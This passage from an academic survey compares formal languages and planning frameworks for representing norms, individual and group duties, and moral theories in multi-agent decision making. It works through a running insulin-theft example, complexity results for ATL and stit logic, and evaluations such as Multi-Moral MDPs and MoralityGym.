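The Game Description Language (GDL) is a machine-readable language for worlds with several agents. Researchers at Stanford developed it for a competition, first held in 2005, in which programs receive the rules of unfamiliar games and have to play them without human help. In the original language, nothing is random and every player sees every move. Michael Thielscher's extension GDL-II, from 2010, adds chance and private observations. Part of the insulin case might look like this:

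```
role(hal).  role(carla).  role(random).
init(has(carla, insulin)).
legal(hal, wait).
legal(hal, take) :- true(has(carla, insulin)).
next(has(hal, insulin)) :- does(hal, take).
sees(carla, broken_window) :- does(hal, take).
goal(carla, 100) :- true(alive(carla)).
```

The `next` rules define the whole next state. Unlike in PDDL, a fact that no rule carries forward becomes false, so the full version needs a rule that carries forward the fact that Carla is alive. The `random` player chooses among its moves with equal probability, so to reproduce the small insulin model it needs 20 moves to choose from after the theft: 12 in which both people live, 3 in which only Hal dies, 3 in which only Carla dies and 2 in which both die.

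A later extension, GDL-III, adds a `knows` keyword, so that rules can depend on what players know. For example, Carla might be able to report Hal only if she knows that he took the vial. The keyword also has a form for *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

In GDL, `legal` means that a move is possible, not that it is lawful. Using it to ban theft would make theft impossible rather than forbidden, which is the same mistake as making Carla's permission a precondition in PDDL. GDL has no construct for norms. Its objectives are scores from 0 to 100 that each player receives at the end of the game, and the players' programs have to supply their own solution concept.

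### What a coalition can bring about

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) to describe what groups of agents can achieve. Its models are *concurrent game structures*. Each consists of states, the facts true in them, the actions available to each agent in each state, and the next state for each joint action. These structures don't include probabilities. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩φ means that the agents in coalition *A* have strategies that guarantee φ whatever the other agents do.

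In the clinic case, ⟨⟨Hal, Carla⟩⟩ X *supplied* is true, where X means "at the next step". ⟨⟨Hal⟩⟩ X *supplied* is false, but ⟨⟨Hal⟩⟩ X ¬*supplied* is true, because Hal can always prevent the supply by staying at home. These formulas describe what agents can do, not what they actually do. *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* (Herzig and Schwarzentruber, 2008) notes that stit logic can express both. The ATL formula ⟨⟨*J*⟩⟩Xφ corresponds to ◇[*J*]Xφ, "it is possible that group *J* sees to it that φ holds next". Without the ◇, the stit formula describes what *J* is actually doing.

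*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) adds operators to ATL that grant and remove actions. In its example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circle of three areas: a salon, a warm balcony and the room of a patient called Bob. The tank moves only if both robots go in the same direction. Robot 1 can go left or right but robot 2 can only go left, so they have to cross the balcony to get from the salon to Bob, and the heat there is bad for the tank. If a designer grants robot 2 the action "right", the robots can reach Bob in one step. If the designer also removes "left" from robot 1 everywhere except in Bob's room, the robots can no longer visit the balcony first.

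Removing actions is a standard way to model norms, often under the name "social laws". Galimullin and colleagues prove that their operators can reproduce the effect of such a law on any finite structure, if each state has its own label. But an agent must always have at least one action, so under their definition, if a removal would take away all of an agent's actions in a state, the agent keeps them all. A norm that forbids everything a robot can do in a state therefore has no effect there, and the formula does not show this.

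In a version with knowledge, changing what an agent can do may have another side effect, which is to change what the agent knows. Suppose robot 2 has only a temperature sensor and cannot distinguish the salon from Bob's room, while robot 1 detects only the strength of the Wi-Fi signal and cannot distinguish the salon from the balcony. Granting robot 2 the action "right" everywhere does not help, because in the salon neither robot knows where it is. But agents always know which actions they have, so if the designer grants "right" only in the salon and tells robot 1 so, both robots learn that they are in the salon and can go straight to Bob.

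*On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) lets the structure change while the system runs. In one example, a security engineer permanently removes routes to an administrative module while a user moves around the system. There is a limit on how much the engineer can change at each step. Checking whether the engineer has a strategy that works is PSPACE-complete. When the formula lists the changes, as in the logic of Galimullin and colleagues, checking takes polynomial time.

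### When some agents break the rules

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) distinguishes enforcing a norm by *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible, from enforcing it by *sanctioning*, which penalizes them. Deleting a transition is regimentation, so it has the same drawback as a hard constraint.

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, avoid part of this problem by deleting the forbidden transitions only for agents who comply. They then ask whose compliance is needed to achieve the norm's purpose. In their example, four people share one printer, two scanners and three PCs:

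| Person | Needs |
|---|---|
| *a* | Printer and PC |
| *b* | Printer and scanner |
| *c* | Scanner and PC |
| *d* | Scanner |

The agents take turns. The norm is that any agent holding everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. Its purpose is for every agent to get everything it needs again and again. Both *a* and *b* must comply, since either could keep the only printer forever. At least one of *c* and *d* must also comply, since together they could keep both scanners. If these conditions are met, the norm works. Its *resilience*, the number of violators it can tolerate, whoever they are, is therefore 0. If *a* leaves, it is enough for any two of the other three to comply, so the resilience rises to 1.

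Safety engineers often describe robustness in more complicated terms. For example, a system may be safe as long as at least one sensor and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown work. Ågotnes and colleagues provide a small language for such conditions. Checking whether a given group's compliance is enough to achieve the purpose is co-NP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if the purpose is for something to hold on every possible path. To keep the presentation simple, they assign each transition to a single agent, so the clinic case does not fit this version because its outcome depends on two simultaneous choices.

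In *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016), the norms in force depend on a *normative state*, which can change as the system runs. In one example, each producer keeps a number that determines which customer it must serve in the current round. A fixed set of norms is the special case with one normative state. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts violations by type. Its system penalises trolls and ignores them when the rules come up for reform, but it records some other disobedience as a sign that a rule may need changing.

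### Time, agency and obligation in one logic

The temporal stit logic of Rong and Ding (2025) represents time, agency and obligation together. It has a stit operator for each agent and one for all the agents acting together, the temporal operators "next" and "until", and an obligation operator Oᵢ for each agent. At every moment, each agent has at least one allowed action. Oᵢ*A* is true if *A* holds on every history in which *i* now performs an allowed action.

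The logic can express several of the legal relations that Wesley Hohfeld described in 1917. Hal's duty to pay Carla is O_Hal [Hal] *p*, and so is her claim against him. A power, which planning languages handle badly, takes a longer formula. If a shop has offered Hal a phone, he has the power

◇[Hal] X (O_Hal [Hal] *pay* ∧ O_shop [shop] *deliver*).

This means that he can now see to it that, at the next moment, he ought to pay and the shop ought to deliver.

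One of Rong and Ding's examples shows how easy such a language is to misread. They write the rule that a borrower must pay interest until the loan is repaid as U(*repaid*, O[*pay interest*]), with the agent's name omitted here. Their formal definition of U gives the formula this meaning, but their prose explanation reverses the two parts, so the formula would mean that the loan stays repaid until a duty to pay interest begins. Even under the formal definition, the formula is true only if the borrower eventually repays, so it is false of a borrower who defaults, even though that borrower had the duty all along.

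Rong and Ding acknowledge that their logic does not explain why some actions are allowed, or how duties persist over time. For example, it does not imply that Hal still has to pay tomorrow if he fails to pay today. It also does not represent duties as owed to anyone in particular. Rong and Ding leave out an operator for what agents ought to do in coordination because they doubt that the law should use one.

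The last omission matters in the clinic case because separate lists of allowed actions for Hal and Carla cannot express a rule that they must either both go or both stay. If each is allowed to do either, one can go while the other stays without anyone doing something forbidden. Forbidding one of Hal's actions would also exclude one of the two acceptable outcomes.

### A duty that belongs to the pair

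Ruhr University Bochum's *Seeing to it that and Obligations* describes Horty's approach, which assigns each history a numerical utility. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. When there are finitely many options, an agent ought to see to it that *A* if every undominated option guarantees *A*. The same definition works for groups.

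With the clinic's values, going gives Hal 10 if Carla goes and 0 if she stays, while staying gives him 0 if she goes and 6 if she stays. Neither option dominates the other, so Hal has no duty to go, and for the same reason Carla has none either. Together they have four options, worth 10, 0, 0 and 6. Both going dominates the rest, so the pair ought to see to it that both go. If both stay at home, the pair has failed in its duty although neither person has done anything wrong.

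Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte show in *Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency* that a language cannot, in general, define the pair's duty in terms of what individuals ought to do. They compare 27 languages that differ in whether they can describe the actions and duties of individuals, of groups or of neither, and find 18 levels of expressive power. Adding group duties makes a language more expressive even if it can already describe individual duties and what groups do. Their proofs assume at least three agents. They also show that one new expression, "group *G* performs an admissible joint action", is enough to define group duties: *G* ought to see to it that *A* if *A* holds whenever *G* acts admissibly.

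However, their models give each outcome a value of only 0 or 1, which is too coarse for the clinic case. If the value is 1 only when both agents go, going dominates staying for Hal, so he has an individual duty to go. If the value is also 1 when both stay, he has no such duty, but the pair then has a duty only to make the same choice. A formalism therefore needs at least three grades of value to state the clinic case, as well as joint actions, a rule for ranking them and an obligation operator for groups.

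It also requires a decision about which sets of agents count as groups. Khaitovich (2023), in *Fixing Group STIT*, points out that not every set of agents is a collective, and asks what makes agency collective. Porello, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Group Norms*, adapts Christian List's classification of attitudes as aggregated, common or corporate. Roughly, an aggregated attitude summarises what the members think, a common one is held by all of them, each aware that the others hold it, and a corporate one belongs to the group as an agent. A hospital might have corporate duties, but Hal and Carla have no organisation that could bear them.

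Suppose Hal goes to the clinic and Carla stays at home. Neither is passively responsible for the failure in Ramírez Abarca's sense, since neither could have ensured success alone. But the pair is responsible if we apply the definition to groups. Under the but-for test, however, each of them caused the failure, because they would have shared the vial if Hal had stayed, and they would have got the supply if Carla had gone.

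If both stay, neither counts as a cause of the failure to secure the clinic's supply, even under the but-for test, because one going alone would not have secured it. The pair is then responsible, but neither member is individually responsible. That is awkward if the agents are robots from two companies and a court has to decide who pays. A designer could instead give each robot a duty to find out whether the other will cooperate and, if so, to do its part. A robot that never asked would then have broken a duty of its own. To write this duty, the designer needs a language that can describe communication and what each robot knows about the other.

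### What it costs to compute

The results in the table show how much harder the problems become with more agents. NEXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time, and no method can always solve them in polynomial time. An undecidable problem is one that no program can answer correctly in every case.

| Problem | Conditions | Difficulty |
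|---|---|---|
| Is there a joint policy with at least a given value? | Decentralised POMDP, two or more agents, no more steps than states | NEXPTIME-complete |
| | The same, but with no limit on the number of steps | Undecidable |
| Can a coalition guarantee its goal (ATL)? | Everyone sees the whole state | P-complete |
| | Partial observation, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| | Partial observation, perfect recall | Undecidable |
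| Can a stit formula be true? | One agent | NP-complete |
| | Two or more agents, individual actions only | NEXPTIME-complete |
| | Three or more agents, any groups | Undecidable |

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved the first result in 2002. With one agent, the same problem is only PSPACE-complete, because the agent can rely on a belief state. With two agents, each must also allow for what the other may have seen. Suppose each agent has two actions, gets one of two observations after each step, and makes five decisions. A deterministic policy picks an action for each of the 31 possible observation sequences, so each agent has 2³¹ policies, or about two billion, and the two agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of policies.

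If the agents can share all their observations freely after every step, the problem reduces to an ordinary POMDP. If each agent fully observes and controls its own part of the world, and only the reward connects the agents, the problem is NP-complete. Without a limit on the number of steps, even the single-agent problem is undecidable. But if rewards are discounted, a program can find a joint policy as close to optimal as required, because rewards far in the future hardly count.

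For ATL, *perfect recall* means that agents can use everything they have observed so far. In 2011 Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea published a proof that model checking is then undecidable, even though the game structure is finite. The undecidability arises when members of a coalition observe different things. Model checking becomes decidable if the agents can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees, or if their memory is limited. With no memory, the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning that a program with access to a solver for NP problems could answer in polynomial time. A robot without memory cannot keep track of a promise unless state enrichment adds a record of the promise that the robot can observe.

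The results for individual stit come from *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007). Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that the logic is undecidable when there are three or more agents and arbitrary groups are allowed, and that no finite set of axioms in the usual form captures it. With three agents, we can picture each history as a point in a three-dimensional grid, with one coordinate for each agent's choice. If two agents fix their choices, only the third coordinate can vary. The stit operators for pairs of agents therefore correspond to movement along the three axes, and a logic with these three kinds of movement was already known to be undecidable.

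A program can still check a stit formula in a particular finite model. But a hospital may want to know whether its code of group duties is consistent before anyone has built a model of the wards, and no program can answer that question in every case.

Limiting the groups can make the question decidable again. Khaitovich notes that this works if the collection of groups is small enough in a suitable sense, and the logic of Rong and Ding has operators only for single agents and for everyone together. Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that the problem is NP-complete if the groups are nested, meaning that of any two groups, one contains the other. This condition fits a hierarchy in which the night nurses belong to the ward staff and the ward staff to the hospital staff, but not a surgical team, a night shift and an infection-control team where each pair shares different members. Herzig and Schwarzentruber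 conjecture that the problem is undecidable with as few as three groups if the groups and their pairwise overlaps are all different.

In *ATL with contexts*, Troquard and Walther combine the ingredients in a richer version of ATL, which they propose as a unifying framework for time, ability, strategies and agency. This version meets the same obstacle, because they prove that, if the models may have infinitely many states and moves, no program can decide for every formula whether it can be true.

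## Frameworks that join the ingredients in one planning model

Some researchers start from a model that a planner can already use and add entries for norms, values or moral theories, instead of extending a logic until it covers everything. The results are closer to a usable specification than most of the logics above. However, several of these entries hold a function that the designer has to write, and that function can compute anything a program can. This may give the framework real expressive power, or it may just leave the moral content in ordinary code, like the Python answer in Section 1. A fair test is whether a program other than the one that runs the function could work out from the entry what it forbids.

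### Goals and norms in one planning problem

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, extend STRIPS to a *normative practical reasoning problem*:

⟨*FL*, Δ, *A*, *G*, *N*⟩

*FL* is the set of facts that can change, and Δ contains those that are true at the start. Each action in *A* has preconditions, effects and a duration, and its preconditions must stay true until it ends. Each goal in *G* consists of some required facts and a value. Each norm in *N* has five parts: whether it is an obligation or a prohibition, the action that triggers it, the action it concerns, a deadline and a penalty. Hal's duty to pay could look like this:

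⟨obligation, take insulin, pay Carla, 7, 3⟩

If Hal takes the insulin, he has to pay Carla within seven units of time or lose 3 points. The utility of a plan is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it violates. An answer set program finds the plans with the highest utility.

In an example from Shams and colleagues, a program plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. One norm requires the agent to stop distributing water within two time units of detecting poison in it, and breaking this norm carries a penalty of 10. The hospital needs water. If stopping the supply would prevent the hospital from opening, a plan that achieves both goals and leaves the poisoned water running scores 25 + 18 − 10 = 33, while a plan that obeys the norm and only sets up the camp scores 18. Shams and colleagues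 intend the agent to break a norm when an important goal requires it, but here obeying the norm is the sensible choice, and the agent would choose it only if the penalty were above 25.

A specification in this formalism contains no functions written by the designer, so any program can read all of it. This restriction also makes the formalism much less expressive. Only actions can trigger a norm, so "obliged to pay, if able" requires two versions of the theft action, one for when Hal has money and one for when he has none. A late fee cannot be expressed directly either, because missing a deadline is not an action. The formalism covers one agent, has no probabilities, and treats everything that no norm prohibits as permitted.

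### Causes, goods and duties in separate models

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object to programs that already contain the moral answers. One earlier program forbade intentional killing, but somebody had to state for each action whether it was an intentional killing. They want the program to work this out, so they divide the specification into four models:

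- The action model describes facts, events and their effects, in a modified event calculus.
- The causal model traces which events follow from which actions.
- The model of the Good determines which events are good or bad, and by how much.
- The model of the Right uses the other three to determine which actions are permissible.

They test the framework on a doctor who has to choose among three experimental treatments.

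| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of the patients Gamma cures survive only because they receive organs from the 30 it kills. The program applies eight principles to each treatment. If the Good consists in being helpful, a cure counts +1 and a death −1, so Alpha totals −5, Beta 5 and Gamma 20, and act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. The doctrine of double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma uses deaths as a means to cures.

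Berreby and colleagues then replace the model of the Good with one based on the right to life and leave the rest unchanged. The new model counts as good any event that affects people without violating their right to life, even if it leaves them as ill as before. The totals become 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so act utilitarianism now permits only Alpha. Because the model of the Good is separate from the rest, it is easy to find the definition that reversed the verdict and to see that it is strange.

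Their version of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means has a worse problem. It forbids any action with a consequence that involves people but is not one of the action's aims. The doctor's only aim is to cure, and the program counts "no change" as a consequence that involves the patient, so the rule would forbid a perfectly safe treatment that failed to help one person. But a reader can find this mistake in a few lines of logic, which is a reason to write principles in a language with a fixed meaning.

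In this framework, the principles are part of the specification, but the writer must supply aims and weights as facts. The framework represents intention only through those aims, simulates one action at a time and models a single agent. It has no probabilities, and represents each treatment's success rate as a fixed number of patients.

### Moral theories inside a decision process

Kolker and colleagues combine probabilities with several moral theories. Their *Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process*, of which the small insulin model is an example, is a tuple

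⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *s*₀, *H*, *M*, *C*, *L*⟩.

The states, actions, transition probabilities and horizon are standard, and *s*₀ is the initial state. *C* is a set of *moral considerations*, which replace the reward function. *M* is a set of moral theories, each of which uses some of the considerations. *L* ranks the theories, with ties allowed.

A moral consideration has five parts, shown here for a utilitarianism that counts each death as −10 and for an absolute ban on theft.

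| Part | Utilitarianism | Ban on theft |
|---|---|---|
| The type of moral worth | Any real number | "Violated" or "not violated" |
| A judgement of each step | −10 for each death | "Violated" if the step is a theft |
| A way to combine possible futures | Average, weighted by probability | "Violated" if any possible future is |
| A preference | Higher is better | "Not violated" is better |
| A test of consistency | Values are consistent if they are very close | Values are consistent only if they are equal |

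The third part gives the framework an advantage over a single reward because, for the ban, it does not depend on how likely a theft is. The solver uses the last part to check whether its estimates have converged.

A moral theory adds a rule for when one argument attacks another. The rule comes from Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, which judges a decision by looking back on it from each of its possible outcomes. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, first turned this into a program, for single decisions only. In an example they take from Hansson, someone can either have an apple or toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. A person who takes the apple can later object that they gave up a good chance of something far better. A person who tosses the coin and loses has nothing, but the risk was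 still worth taking. The procedure therefore recommends the toss, without needing a number for how much better the holiday is than the apple.

In the version for policies, each possible history of each policy provides an argument that the policy was right. An argument for policy π′ with history *h*′ attacks an argument for policy π with history *h* if some theory answers yes to two questions:

1. Did *h* turn out worse than *h*′?
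2. Was π expected to do worse than π′?

The second question excludes complaints that depend on hindsight. A higher-ranked theory blocks the attack if it prefers π. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the probability that it ends in a history under attack, summed over the theories. The program chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

### Hal's score

With utilitarianism as the only theory, waiting for both hours has an expected value of −8.4 and taking the insulin at once has −5.

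| Policy | History | Probability | Value | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 | No |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | Yes |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 | Yes |
| Take | Both live | 0.60 | 0 | No |
| Take | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | No |
| Take | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | No |
| Take | Both die | 0.10 | −20 | No |

If Hal dies waiting, a good objection is that taking the insulin had better prospects and could have saved him without killing Carla. If Hal takes the insulin and both die, the result is worse than anything waiting could have caused, but waiting still had worse prospects. Waiting therefore scores 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84, and taking the insulin scores 0.

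With a single utilitarian theory, hypothetical retrospection always agrees with maximising expected utility, so it only makes a difference when other theories are involved. No argument can attack the policy with the highest expected value, because the answer to the second question is always no. Every policy with a lower expected value has at least one history worse than the best history of the top policy, so its score is above zero.

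Suppose we add the ban on theft at the same rank. Every history in which Hal takes the insulin is now open to the objection that he could have obeyed the ban, so taking it scores 1 and Hal should wait. (That follows the description in the text. The printed formula counts every attacking argument separately, which would give 3 because waiting has three histories, but the verdict is the same.)

These scores do not depend on how bad a death is. If each death counted −10,000 instead of −10, waiting would still score 0.84 and taking the insulin 1. The procedure counts justified complaints to avoid setting an exchange rate between thefts and deaths, but a complaint about a minor theft then counts as much as one about a death. Many people who are unsure whether theft is always wrong would still want the number of lives at stake to matter.

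### The larger experiment

For their experiments, Kolker and colleagues put Hal's delivery 200 minutes away and divide the time into ten-minute steps. Hal dies with probability 0.6 at each step without insulin, so his chance of surviving all 20 steps at home is about one in 90 million. He can go to Carla's house, with a 0.2 chance of arrest, and search it. He can also leave a large payment, which has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin, or a small one, which has a 0.1 chance. Without her insulin, Carla dies with probability 0.1 at each step.

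They ran seven configurations on a laptop, five times each.

| Theories, by rank | Hal's policy | Score | Solutions | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare = Carla's welfare | Steal | 0.109 | 8 | 52.2 |
| Carla's welfare, then Hal's | Stay at home | 0 | 8 | 53.0 |
| Hal's welfare, then Carla's | Steal | 0 | 8 | 66.4 |
| Hal's welfare = Carla's = ban on theft | Steal | 0.237 | 8 | 70.2 |
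| Hal's welfare = ban on uncompensated theft, then Carla's | Steal and leave the large payment | 0.147 | 8 | 77.0 |
| Carla's welfare, with a budget | Best for Carla within the budget | 0 | 4 | 52.1 |
| Carla's welfare = ban on theft, with a budget | Best for Carla within the budget | 0 | 4 | 62.5 |

Adding the ban at equal rank made Hal wait in the small model, but it does not in the fourth row. The ban raises the score for stealing by 0.237 − 0.109 = 0.128. This matches the probability that Hal gets as far as the theft, which is the product of the probabilities that he survives the journey (0.4), avoids arrest (0.8) and survives the search (0.4). The ban counts only against histories in which he steals. If the theft were certain, stealing would score about 1.1 and waiting about 1, so Hal would wait. Here the ban has little effect because he will probably die before he reaches the insulin.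 It is hard to see why a plan to steal should be more acceptable because it is likely to fail.

The fifth score is consistent with the same calculation. The large payment fails to cover the cost with probability 0.3, and 0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 is about 0.147. This suggests that Carla's welfare had equal rank in that run too, although the published table gives it a lower rank.

The last two rows use an extension with goals, costs and a budget. Kolker and colleagues introduce the budget because a purely ethical policy might never finish its task. For example, a program that manages a company's investments could keep donating to charity until the company was bankrupt. In Hal's case, each step costs 1, the budget is 18.5, and the goal is for him to have insulin. A solution must have some chance of reaching the goal, which Hal can do only by stealing. All the solutions therefore rank equally under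 the ban, and it attacks none of them. Hal's policy gets a perfect score of 0 even though it includes a theft, so a score of 0 means only that no available policy was better.

### What the assumptions exclude

The planner assumes that moral worth is additive, which roughly means that if one future is better than another, it must stay better whatever happened earlier. A rule that the second vial should go to whoever did not get the first breaks this assumption unless the state records who got the first. The ban on theft satisfies the assumption, but it depends only on whether a history contains a theft, so two thefts are no worse than one in the final comparison. For the ban to still matter after the first theft, the model would have to count violations.

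Policies are deterministic, so a fair lottery has to be modelled as an event. The model also has only one decision-maker, so Carla makes no choices even in the larger version.

Some parts of this framework pass the test for designer-written entries better than others. With finitely many states and actions, the judgement of each step is a table that any program can read. The rule that combines possible futures and the rule of attack can be arbitrary functions. For expected utility and absolute bans, the only kinds of theory used in the experiments, each function takes one line. For a more complicated theory, the framework specifies the functions' inputs and outputs but provides no language for writing them. The designer would also have to check that the theory is additive.

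### One moral principle as a constraint

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep an ordinary reward for the task and put the ethics into a constraint. Their system has three parts: a decision process, an *ethical context* containing the information that the ethics requires, and a *moral principle* ρ, which labels every policy as moral or immoral. The solver then looks for the policy that does the following:

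maximise *V*^π subject to ρ(π)

Makarova and Abbas divide the work in the same way, but they write their constraint as a logical formula. Svegliato and colleagues give three simple examples of moral principles, each loosely based on an ethical theory.

| Theory | What the designer supplies | A policy is moral if |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | A set of forbidden states | It has no chance of entering any of them |
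| Prima facie duties | Duties, penalties for neglecting them, and a tolerance | Its expected total penalty is within the tolerance |
| Virtue ethics | Records of what a moral exemplar did | Each of its actions matches what an exemplar did in that state |

They tested these on a simulated self-driving car with three routes. The *price of morality* is the largest loss of task value in any state compared with an unconstrained policy. Forbidding the car to exceed the speed limit gave a price of morality between 14.55% and 20.12%, depending on the route. Copying cautious exemplars who also avoided highways and crowded places gave one between 30.28% and 94.43%.

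In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics had to make the car obey a rule about speed and pedestrians. Each tried this once by changing the reward and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance. When they filled in the duties, penalties and tolerance, every expert produced an optimal policy that obeyed the rule, in 24 minutes on average. Changing the reward took 45 minutes on average, and most of the policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. Seven people is very few, but this is some of the only evidence on whether separating norms from rewards helps the people who write specifications.

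In the general definition, ρ can be any function from policies to "moral" or "immoral", so it can express every possible way of sorting the policies, but only in a trivial sense. The three examples, by contrast, are templates in which the designer supplies sets, numbers or records, and each principle becomes a linear constraint that a standard solver can handle. The experts in the study filled in one of these templates rather than writing a moral principle from scratch, so the result supports the templates more than the general definition.

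A true-or-false principle also does not rank the policies that violate it, so if no policy satisfies it, the system returns nothing. In that case, Svegliato and colleagues advise the developers to reconsider the design. Kolker and colleagues see this as a drawback, and their method returns the policy with the lowest score instead. Returning nothing may be safer for a hospital robot that can stop and call a nurse, but Hal does not have that option.

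### Other people's interests

*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein) extends this approach to theories that must consider particular people. The *moral community* is the set of agents whose interests count. The ethical context includes a set of states and a value function for each of these agents. It can also include the probability that another agent is in a given state and that the system's actions will move that agent to a different one.

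Their version of the Golden Rule requires that no action reduce anyone's expected value by more than a tolerance τ. Suppose Carla's value function gives 0 if she is alive and −10 if she is dead. If Hal takes her insulin, she has a 0.25 chance of dying, which reduces her expected value by 2.5. Hal may take it if τ is at least 2.5; otherwise he must wait. Their act utilitarianism requires each action to come within τ of the highest possible total value for the community. Their version of John Rawls's veil of ignorance limits how much the agent's value may differ from other agents' values in states that are alike except for certain hidden facts, such as who has right of way.

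Nashed and colleagues tried these principles on a car that has right of way where two lanes merge and can either let another car in or drive on. Under act utilitarianism, the car's choice depends on the value of τ. It always lets the other car in when τ is below 1.8, sometimes does when τ is between 1.8 and 3.8, and never does when τ is above 3.8.

The probabilities matter just as much. When Nashed and colleagues replaced the effects of the car's actions on others with uniform probabilities, the car drove on at every tolerance, under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule. The probabilities are only numbers in a table, so they pass the test in principle. But if the car and another driver each have 100 states, the table of effects for that one driver has 100⁴ = 100 million entries. Most will usually be zero, but in practice somebody will write code to produce the rest, and a committee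 that wants to know how the car treats cyclists will have to read that code.

The other agents have interests but make no choices. Nashed and colleagues note that planning for all the agents together would be most accurate, but usually takes too much computation.

### Ranked norms and trolleys

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a tuple ⟨φ, ρ_φ, *f*, *D*⟩. The label φ names a pattern of behaviour, and the "designer-specified" function ρ_φ gives the expected degree, from 0 to 1, to which a policy shows that pattern. The force *f* is the norm's priority, and *D* states whether the norm prescribes or prohibits the pattern. A policy scores ρ_φ on a norm that prescribes the pattern and 1 − ρ_φ on one that prohibits it. A *Morality Chain* is a list of norms in order of force, and no two may have the same force.

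To get a single number, they take a weighted average of these scores. The lowest norm has weight 1, and each higher norm has the weight

*w* = (sum of all lower weights + 1) ÷ β,

where β is the smallest difference in a score that should matter. For two norms and β = 0.01, the weights are 1 and (1 + 1) ÷ 0.01 = 200. In a chain of six norms, the top weight is about 20.8 billion.

In one scenario, a trolley is about to kill five people. The robot must choose between doing nothing, diverting the trolley so that it kills three others, and pushing one person in front of it. One norm prohibits causing harm by a personal act such as pushing. The other prohibits deaths, and the severity of the violation is proportional to the number of deaths.

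| Action | Deaths | Score with personal harm ranked first | Score with number of deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Both orders rank the actions as intended. But when personal harm comes first, the difference between five deaths and three changes the score by only 0.002, so a robot can score 0.995 while letting five people die.

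The weights also only approximate a lexicographic order. A 0.001 chance of causing personal harm lowers the weighted sum by 0.2, while going from complete failure to complete success on the lower norm raises it by 1. This is arguably an improvement, since a strict lexicographic order would let five people die to avoid a tiny risk of pushing someone. However, each norm's score is an average over histories, so the metric is equivalent to assigning one number to each history. It therefore has the same problem with fair lotteries as other objectives of that kind.

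The benchmark has 98 trolley problems, set in small grid worlds where a robot also has a destination to reach. Rosen and colleagues trained four kinds of agent and compared them with a random agent. The results cover 14 combinations of a chain and a scenario.

| Agent | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task reward minus a penalty for moral costs | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| Trained under a limit on moral costs | 0.470 | 0.906 |
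| Random actions | 0.051 | 0.955 |
| Trained with a penalty that adjusts to keep moral costs under a limit | 0.019 | 0.764 |
| Trained on the task reward only | 0.019 | 0.520 |

The random agent beat the agent trained only on the task in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the agent with the adjusting penalty in 13. In one scenario where the robot could sacrifice itself, the random agent scored 0.955 and the agent trained only on the task scored 0.192. The agent with the fixed penalty came first in every combination. That is a good result for turning norms into penalties, but not very surprising, because this agent's penalties used the same weights as the metric.

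Those penalties also apply only the first time an agent breaks a rule in each run. After an agent has pushed one person, a rule against pushing people gives it no reason not to push somebody else. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order cannot represent tragic dilemmas in which two norms have equal force.

Morality Chains do worst on the test for designer-written entries. Rosen and colleagues adapt a scheme from cognitive science that records behaviour and context separately, but they combine both in the label φ. Hal has a duty to pay Carla within seven days if he has taken her insulin and has money. In a chain, this duty would become the label "repay" with a force and the modality "prescribed", and the deadline and both conditions would be inside the function. A reader of the chain would learn how important the duty is, but not what it requires.

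### Norms as limits, values as aims

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) is the newest of these proposals and presents only a sketch of a formalism. It treats norms as constraints, which conduct either satisfies or violates, and values as objectives, which conduct can promote to different degrees. Each norm marks some combinations of state and action as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Together the norms define an acceptable region, and the agent chooses the highest-value action inside it. If the region contains no action for some state, the norms conflict. Whoever writes the norms must also choose whether actions that no norm mentions are all acceptable or all unacceptable by default.

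This is clear and would suit a common language well. But in both examples of an acceptable region, an obligatory action is just one of the acceptable actions. If paying Carla is obligatory and no norm forbids keeping the money, Hal may keep it. To prevent this, the writer of the specification has to prohibit every alternative or add a rule that does so automatically. The value function also scores one action at a time, so each score must already account for anything that matters later.

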